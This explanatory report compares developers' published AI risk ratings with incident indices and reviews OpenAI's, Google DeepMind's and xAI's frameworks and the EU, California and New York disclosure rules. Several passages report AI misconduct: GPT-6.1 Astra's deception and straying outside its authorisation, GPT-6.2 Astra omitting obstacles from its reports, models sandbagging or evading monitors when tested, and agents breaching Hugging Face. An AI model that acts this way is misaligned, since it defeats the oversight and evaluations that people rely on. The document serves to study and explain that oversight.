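# Published risk ratings of AI models, and how they differ from indices of incidents and evidence

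## What a model's risk rating says, and what an index of incidents says

A risk rating is a single label or number that sums up the danger of an AI model, or of a stated set of models, at one date. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers publish ratings when they release a model or soon after. The rating usually appears within much longer material that includes test results, descriptions of safeguards and the company's conclusions. Everything a developer publishes about one model's dangers makes up that model's risk profile. Independent testers, security companies and research institutes also publish ratings, sometimes as a composite score, which weights and combines several test results into one number.

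An incident index is a running count, sometimes weighted, of harmful events or near misses across many AI systems. A related measure, the evidence index, is a running judgement about AI risk as a whole, which its maintainers revise as findings and events come in. Both accumulate over years and still include models that their developers withdrew long ago. A model's risk rating applies only to a single date. It can fall quickly when the developer adds a safeguard or replaces the model, even while the incident count keeps rising.

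### The parts of a risk

Capability is what a model is able to do, such as find a flaw in a bank's software or explain a step in making a pathogen. Propensity is how often a model does something harmful when it is able to. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, lists the two separately in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers who have to meet European and Californian rules. The template puts offensive hacking, persuasion and self-replication among the capabilities, and hallucination and power-seeking among the propensities. Deception is rightly on both lists, because a model may be skilled at deceiving people and almost never do it, or do it often and badly.

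The template also lists "affordances", the circumstances in which a model works: its tools, how closely people oversee it, and how many users it has. The number of users affects exposure, the amount of use during which harm could have occurred. For an agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task with software tools), a natural unit of exposure is the run. The template then lists safeguards, which stop or limit harm: refusal training, filters, monitoring, access limits, and security against theft of the model.

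A simple formula shows how the parts combine:

expected harm per year = N × c × p × (1 − s) × L

Here N is the exposure, in runs per year, and c is the share of runs in which the model would be able to do the harm. The propensity, p, is the share of those runs in which it attempts the harm. Safeguards stop a share s of the attempts, and L is the severity, the average harm from an attempt that gets through. The factors before L multiply to give the likelihood, expressed as the expected number of harmful events per year. Multiplying the likelihood by L gives the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

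This is only a sketch, and the factors are not independent. A more capable model may be better at evading a monitor, so s may fall as c rises. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, could go under p or s, and an assessor who enters it under both counts it twice. When a person misuses the model, p also depends on that person. Testers have to measure p in staged situations, and a model that recognises the test (evaluation awareness) may behave differently there than in ordinary use.

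### Why higher capability calls for stronger safeguards

Judging whether a risk is acceptable requires a limit to compare it with. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, call this limit the risk tolerance and prefer to express it as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a limit on the probability of a described scenario, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They follow the example of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

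A tolerance in this form is of little use to an engineer testing a model, so Campos and colleagues translate it into pairs of measurable thresholds. One threshold applies to a "key risk indicator", a stand-in for the danger, such as the model's score on a chosen set of hacking tasks. The other applies to a "key control indicator", a stand-in for the strength of the safeguards. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third.

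The formula above shows why. Suppose a model does one million runs a year, can cause a certain harm in 1% of them, and attempts it in one in a thousand of those. If the tolerance is one harmful event a year, the safeguards must stop at least 90% of the ten attempts. If a new version can cause the harm in 10% of its runs and nothing else changes, there will be a hundred attempts, and the safeguards must stop at least 99%. So for a fixed tolerance, higher measured capability requires stronger measured safeguards. A tenfold increase in use has the same effect, which is easy to overlook because use can grow without any change to the model.

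METR's template pairs a risk tier for cyberattacks with required safeguards. A model enters the tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security good enough to keep most malicious attackers from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that the measures in its template may not be enough for their tiers, and it offers no calculation linking the eight-hour threshold to an amount of harm.

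Campos and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance. Developers set one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and most outsiders could not tell what it was. A reader of a risk profile may therefore understand every test and safeguard and still not know how much risk the company was willing to run. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so capability is the main thing a developer can vary. Under their framework, a developer pauses development if it cannot put the necessary safeguards in place.

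Published labels also differ in whether they describe a model's capabilities or the risk that remains after safeguards. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), developers define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of capabilities and may also include propensities and estimates of risk. A model in a high tier may therefore be highly capable but have excellent safeguards. OpenAI's High and Critical are also levels of capability, whereas Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports assess the remaining risk. Microsoft's framework mixes the two. It rates a model "low" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the model either does not respond to questions about such attacks or responds with information that is already public. A model with deep knowledge and reliable refusals can therefore get the same label as a model with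 no such knowledge, even though the first would be much more useful to someone who got round its refusals.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has one product, an agent that manages customers' files. Model A powers it from January to June and, despite the safeguards, deletes something important twice in every million runs. In July the company replaces it with Model B, which makes the same mistake once in every two million runs, a quarter of Model A's rate. The deletions are equally harmful, and the company's rating depends on harm per run.

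| Quarter | Model in use | Runs (millions) | Incidents in the quarter | Incidents since January | Rating of the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | A | 30 | 60 | 60 | High |
| April–June | A | 30 | 60 | 120 | High |
| July–September | B | 30 | 15 | 135 | Moderate |
| October–December | B | 150 | 75 | 210 | Moderate |

The rating rightly improves in July, because a customer who starts a run in August faces one-fourth of the earlier danger. The running count rises from 120 to 135 in the same quarter. That count can fall only if someone removes old entries, so the rise is not a sign that the new model is worse.

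In the last quarter, customers like Model B and use it five times as much, and 75 incidents occur, more than in any quarter under Model A. The rating stays the same because the rate of incidents per run has not changed. If the company had rated the total harm expected from the product, taking into account how much it is used, it would have had to raise the rating in October above its June level. Both methods are defensible, but readers need to know which one the company chose.

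Suppose a customer discovers in September a deletion that happened in March. The entry belongs to Model A and doesn't affect Model B's incident rate. It may still affect Model B's rating if the same team used the same tests for both models and those tests missed this kind of failure, because an old incident is evidence about the rating method even when the model is gone. Or suppose that Model B, being more capable, has permission to work on whole company archives, and each of its deletions does ten times as much harm. Model B would then have a quarter as many incidents per run as Model A but do two and a half times as much harm. An unweighted count would miss this, which is why some indices weight their entries by severity.

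### From model cards to system cards

The documents that now carry risk ratings began as model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019. A model card was a short sheet listing a trained model's intended uses, its limits and its accuracy for different groups of people. Mitchell and her colleagues were worried that a model could work well on average but badly for some people. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a much longer "system card" that covered dangerous uses and the measures against them but did not give the model an overall risk level.

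Developers began using risk levels when they adopted safety policies. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. A company with written thresholds could report against them at each release. OpenAI, for example, rated its models o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" because they could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. Some developers still call the release report a model card, but the name no longer indicates much about the contents.

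All of this was voluntary, and each company defined its own scale. The policies also cover different dangers. According to METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's policy includes harmful manipulation, while Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

### What developers must publish, as of December 2026

In Europe the duties come from the EU's AI Act. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice or in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The relevant chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report that analyses the risks and describes its measures against them, according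 to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. The public is entitled to less, since signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only "as necessary", according to LexBlog.

The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported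 that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model (roughly, one of the largest by computing power used in training) or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller companies need to report only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing all this information meets the requirement. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. They may redact trade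 secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redaction.

The law does not prescribe a scale, so two companies can comply fully without giving readers a way to rank their models. An analysis for the California State Assembly said the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures. A developer must describe how, if at all, it handles catastrophic risks, which the analysis defines as those involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

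New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state by then, and the registration portal is already open, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's publication duties almost word for word. It counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer as "large" if its group's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Congress has passed no statute that overrides these state laws, but a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would limit new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting,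 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Rules on updating differ considerably between Europe and the two states. Under METR's template, which draws mainly on the EU Code, developers repeat the full assessment of their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model will arrive within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". They also do a new assessment when affordances, including the number of users, change materially. In California and New York, a new or substantially modified model triggers a new report, but growth in use does not. Each developer's own framework describes how the company decides what is substantial. The company in the invented example could therefore leave its July rating unchanged through the busy autumn without breaking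 either state's law.

Both states will also have something like an official incident index. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, and its Office of Emergency Services must begin annual anonymised reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York will allow 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent, and will issue its own annual reports from 2028. These counts will probably be small. New York defines a critical safety incident as one involving death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The deleted files in the example would not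 qualify. Readers will also be unable to match an incident in New York's report to the model whose rating it might call into question, because the state will publish incidents only in anonymised and aggregated form and exempts the individual reports from its freedom of information law.

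## OpenAI's capability levels

OpenAI rates its major models under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on abilities that could lead to severe harm. By severe harm the company means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It assesses each model separately in three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up the development of better AI). The two levels are High and Critical, and a model below High in a category has no named level there. OpenAI does not combine the categories into an overall rating.

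### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI introduced its current levels in April 2025. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the levels more exactly for each category.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the laboratory work without human help |
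| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits across many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

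An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to break in, and a hardened system is one with strong defences. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, either of the two abilities is enough to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI commits not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model must have such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, because people could steal it or misuse it inside the company, or it could do damage there by itself. The measures required for a High model vary by category. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, lists security against theft and safeguards against misuse for biology and cybersecurity, but only security against theft for self-improvement. The post also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about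 a Critical model.

While developing GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model and restricted access to them, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It also began monitoring all internal use of the model with software tools, and the monitor can page someone who can stop the work. Before wider internal use, Astra had to pass tests of whether it would stay within its instructions. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these conditions.

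OpenAI gives models no level in the framework's "research categories", which cover dangers it thinks it cannot yet define or test well enough. These dangers include autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and getting round safety mechanisms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

### How a model gets its level

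OpenAI starts with tests that stand in for the definition. For High in cybersecurity, it studied past incidents that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the test used for each skill. In one test, the model solves professional hacking puzzles. In another, it probes real web applications for flaws without seeing their source code. In the last, called the cyber range, it attacks an imitation computer network in 13 scenarios.

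A model gets 16 tries at each cyber range scenario and passes if it succeeds once. A model that succeeds in one try out of ten would therefore pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). This scoring is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, because a real attacker can also try again, but it makes a pass a poor guide to how often an attack would work. OpenAI adds that the range has no defenders to notice the intrusion and less clutter than a real network. For these reasons it considers excellent results on all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient.

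OpenAI needed harder tests to assess the Critical level. On ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspects that the score is too high because the model may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given but broke in using a different old flaw it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built another version of the benchmark, using only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

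In the trial closest to the definition of Critical, OpenAI's experts gave Astra two real products to attack, a browser and the core of an operating system, along with ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working exploit for the browser. They then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. Astra broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

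These results are impressive, but the definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI reports results for only two targets in this trial. Irregular, an outside security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A stricter assessor might have rated Astra only High. The rating depends on what counts as "hardened" and how many systems count as "many", which the framework leaves to judgement.

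OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and outsiders contribute test results but have no vote. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. For Astra, the group also had an internal report on the safeguards. OpenAI published only a summary of that report because attackers could use the rest.

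It has also become less clear who does the technical work. The first version of the framework assigned it to a Preparedness team, which reported regularly to the advisory group. OpenAI reportedly disbanded that team in August 2026, but the source for this, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), is AI-generated text about press reports.

### From four levels to two

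OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version, appeared in December 2023 and had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. Its categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI gave a model two scores in each category, one before safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and one after. It could release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if none was above high. The required security against theft depended on the score before safeguards, which makes sense because a thief can remove a model's filters.

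OpenAI also gave each model an overall rating, equal to its highest risk rating in any category. In September 2024 it rated o1-preview "medium" overall, with medium ratings for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low ratings for the other two categories.

The 2025 version dropped the two lower levels, the score after safeguards, and the overall rating. It also removed persuasion from the tracked categories. Dropping the score after safeguards matters most to readers who want to know the residual risk. Under the old rules, OpenAI could have released Astra only by publishing a post-safeguard score of medium or lower next to the Critical one, and outsiders could have asked how the safeguards had reduced the risk so much. Now OpenAI publishes the Critical level and its conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't grade the safeguards, so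 readers cannot tell whether they passed easily or barely.

OpenAI describes the change as a simplification, since each remaining level leads to specific commitments. Another blog post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that low and medium had little practical effect, because every decent model would be at least medium and everyone had agreed that medium models could be released. But it describes the four levels as useful for thinking about how dangerous different models were, almost as points on a continuous scale. Two levels show which models have crossed a threshold, but not how close the others are to it.

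### The levels since July 2025

| Date | Model | Level |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry, the first model at that level |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, the first model at that level |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity |
| June 2026 | The three GPT-5.6 models | High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity |
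| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, the first model at that level |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, High in the other two categories |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, below High in self-improvement |

ChatGPT agent could operate a web browser and other software for its user, and GPT-5.3-Codex was a model for programming. OpenAI applied the level to both as a precaution, without firm evidence that either model met the definition. In cybersecurity, OpenAI assigned its first Critical rating seven months after its first High rating.

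OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest version of Astra, on 17 November 2026, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It is the first model that OpenAI has released to outside users with a High level in self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms the levels in the table.

GPT-6 Astra had fallen short of that level in September. In one test, it had to find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to diagnose. It scored 78%, below the mark OpenAI treats as an indication of High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi noted a huge jump by the new model in another test, which measures how much a model can shorten the time needed to train a small language model. He doubted that the tests alone could give a good picture, but thought they were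 good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally.

A level covers only ability, the c in the earlier formula, so the change from September to November does not necessarily mean that customers face more danger from Astra. OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards for GPT-6.2 and limited the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users.

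### Models of different strength with one label

Models with the same label can differ in capability, as GPT-5.5 Instant shows. OpenAI rated this model, which is designed for quick answers, High in cybersecurity because its results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier High model. In the same document, OpenAI called it "significantly less capable" than GPT-5.5 Thinking, which is also High. GPT-5.5 Thinking passed 12 of the 13 cyber range scenarios, and GPT-5.5 Instant passed 10. One scenario GPT-5.5 Instant failed was Basic Command and Control, where the model has to find a permitted communication channel after breaking in.

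The gap is probably wider in ordinary use than in these numbers. To find the limit of GPT-5.5 Instant's ability, OpenAI tested it at a much higher reasoning effort than customers get, and the label reflects that setting.

Two models rated High can also have safeguards of different strength, so a reader cannot infer the strength of a model's safeguards from its level. OpenAI gave its models hard, artificial requests for help with biological weapons and measured how often training alone prevented a harmful answer. It did so 81% of the time for GPT-5.5 Thinking, the more capable model, and 48% of the time for GPT-5.5 Instant. With automatic monitors added, the figures rose to 95% and 92%. Because OpenAI designed the requests to be difficult, these are not rates for normal traffic.

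The problem is worse at the top of the scale, because Critical has no upper limit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are all rated Critical in cybersecurity, and any stronger successor will be too. thezvi suggests OpenAI may need a level above Critical. He read the test results as a moderate improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which the levels cannot show.

OpenAI answers that a level exists to trigger commitments, and that anyone who wants to compare models can use the full results. That is a fair defence of the levels as an internal rule. If two models both need protection against misuse, it may not matter to the company that one is a better hacker. But newspapers and customers see the label far more often than the results behind it, and for them "High" covered everything from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol.

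### Ratings given as a precaution

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results and expert advice. It then treated Astra as if it had crossed the Critical threshold. When OpenAI released the model on 3 September, it wrote without qualification that Astra met the threshold.

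Under the framework, OpenAI can give a model the same level whether it has found a capability or only cannot rule it out. OpenAI tends to write that it is "treating" a model as High when it is being cautious, and that a model "meets" a threshold when it is more confident. Headlines and tables that give only the level, including the table above, don't show this difference.

OpenAI's reason is that tests give only a lower bound on ability. Better prompts, more training, longer runs or new tools could bring out abilities that the testers missed. Waiting for proof could also mean waiting until severe harm has occurred. The case of Astra supports the policy, because OpenAI had safeguards for a Critical model in place before it was certain it had one.

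The drawback is that the level carries less information. In biology, GPT-5.5 Instant clearly beat the expert benchmark on only one of four tests. It fell below the benchmark on two, and on the fourth it scored just above if refusals count as correct answers and below if they don't. OpenAI still rated the model High. If OpenAI rates even its quick-answer model High on results like these, readers can no longer use the label to tell a model that could help a novice make a weapon from one that probably could not.

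OpenAI is less cautious about self-improvement. It considered GPT-5.5 Instant below High in this category because the stronger GPT-5.5 Thinking was also below High. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI's account of it is inconsistent. In one passage it cites evaluations of the finished model, and in another it says it ran none.

### Alignment faults and GPT-6.1 Astra

All three tracked categories concern capability. None covers alignment, which here means whether the model does what its developer and users intend.

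This mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company publicly said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, added that the model had done badly on alignment tests and had shown more deception. These are failures of propensity and would not have changed any of the model's three levels, so a reader who followed only the levels would have had no reason to expect the cancellation.

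OpenAI's decisions evidently take into account more than its capability levels. The company did stop GPT-6.1 Astra. It also reports alignment results in a separate part of each system card, and it counts unauthorised action by the model itself as one of the two main dangers its cybersecurity safeguards must address. In a simulation with over 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs of misalignment whenever outside users run it with tools.

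That is reassuring about this decision, but OpenAI has no published threshold for alignment. Although it has committed in advance to what it will do when a model reaches High in cybersecurity, it has no equivalent threshold for deception. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra did not. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested.

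Alignment can affect the capability levels too, if a model recognises a test and holds back. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected. GPT-6.2 Astra then did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High in biology, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi thinks the most likely explanation is that the model sensed the tests and was less inclined to do well. This is a guess, and different questions or more cautious refusals could also explain the disagreement. Holding back would matter most near a threshold. OpenAI says it is beginning to prepare for a model that is Critical in biology, and a model that held back could reach that level without anyone noticing.

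### David Robinson's criticism

On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. According to Voice of Sikkim, Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He headed the transparency team within safety systems, according to press reports relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026).

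Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. He did not argue that the company had given a model the wrong level. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His main example was the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He thinks new rules would not be enough because the fault lies in the culture, and that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

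OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company works to keep its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He also mentioned stronger security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators and better monitoring.

The events of the summer partly support each side. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before any outside user had it, at a commercial cost. But the framework's strictest protections apply during development only after OpenAI has recognised that a model may be Critical. By its own account, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after the Hugging Face breach and concluded soon afterwards that Astra might have reached that level, whereas a nuclear plant of the kind Robinson has in mind would have had the controls in place first.

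## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and xAI's pass marks

OpenAI relies on its leaders' judgement to decide when a model has reached High or Critical. Google DeepMind also relies on judgement, but it sets an alert threshold below each of its most serious levels to give itself warning. In 2025, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, instead chose a published benchmark and set a score that its models had to stay under.

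### Google's levels and the alerts below them

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions of the company's framework since May 2024. The latest, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April. Google sets a "critical capability level" by tracing the main routes through which a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. The April version added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

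| Area | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cybersecurity | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | None | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result |
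| AI research and misalignment | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its seriously undermining human control | Has substantially sped up AI progress, or can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI at about the same cost |

For the three kinds of misuse, Google compares the model's help with what people could do without generative AI. A model can therefore still reach a level even if a rival's model offers the same help. None of the definitions contains a test score.

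An alert threshold has to be far enough below the critical level to flag that a model may reach that level before Google's next full assessment. As a hypothetical example, if a model would reach the critical level at a score of 80 on some test, and models gain up to 10 points between assessments, the alert should go off at 70. If the rate of progress doubles, the alert should go off at 60, or Google should assess its models twice as often.

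Google's alert thresholds may draw on test results, experts' assessments and other information, and the framework gives no figure for any of them. For the AI research levels, Google may also use what it knows about its own progress, because it thinks nobody else is likely to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does.

When a model passes an alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response, usually more safeguards. If the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold. This is sensible, since an alert that goes off for every model is useless. But "alert reached" may then refer to different thresholds in different reports, and if a later model sets off no alert, an outsider cannot tell whether the model is weaker or the threshold is higher.

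### Cybersecurity, from test to verdict

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how Google applied these steps to an earlier Gemini model. Google gave the model hacking puzzles at undergraduate, graduate and professional level to test whether it could attack on its own. It also used eight challenges, covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden, to test how much the model would help a human attacker. Google concluded that the model had crossed the alert threshold for helping attackers but had reached neither of the two critical levels then in use, one for autonomous attacks and one for help to attackers. The current framework has no separate level for autonomous attacks.

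Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, also reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, at the end of September 2026 and published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. The report's verdict is harder to classify. As quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cybersecurity and for biological information, or the tracked level for stealth. The word "approaching" suggests an alert, but "cannot rule out" resembles OpenAI's precautionary rating of Astra, and thezvi takes the finding to mean that Argon has potentially crossed key thresholds. The wording is even odder for stealth, because the tracked level is itself defined as the point where Google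 cannot rule out a loss of control.

Google supports the cybersecurity verdict with an account of likely attackers, its own assessment and outside testing. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports several results that Google announced at launch. Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench v1, a test of fixing security flaws, and tied for first place. In a test by the security company Wiz, it probed live web systems without seeing their source code and was better at finding flaws than Google's specialised Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Argon is clearly a strong model for security work, but the framework has no rule for turning such scores into an estimate of how much more harm attackers could do. thezvi complained that the safety report often gave scores he could not interpret. He also noticed that it compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash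 and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always won.

Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level. It supports that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. It may consider how well the safeguards work, how large the release is, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies' models offer. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker protection, Google may decide that its own release adds little risk. Competitors' models may therefore affect the decision to release Argon, but not its capability rating. Weighing rivals' models this way is reasonable for one company, but if every company did it, the least protected model would set the standard for all of them.

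The size of the release mattered for Argon. Google first gave the model to vetted cyber defenders without the usual cybersecurity restrictions, and planned to offer it to paying customers later with stronger safeguards.

Google defends relying on judgement by saying that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, to balance safety with innovation. thezvi thinks such overall judgements work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. He has found the three major labs' practical decisions reasonable so far, but says none of them will commit to anything.

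### xAI's limit on lying

xAI did commit to a number, after a slow start. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, as Fortune (2025) reported, although it had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its risk assessments. In August it published a Risk Management Framework and its first model card. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the framework's condition for release on misalignment: a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". xAI said it planned to add limits on other benchmarks.

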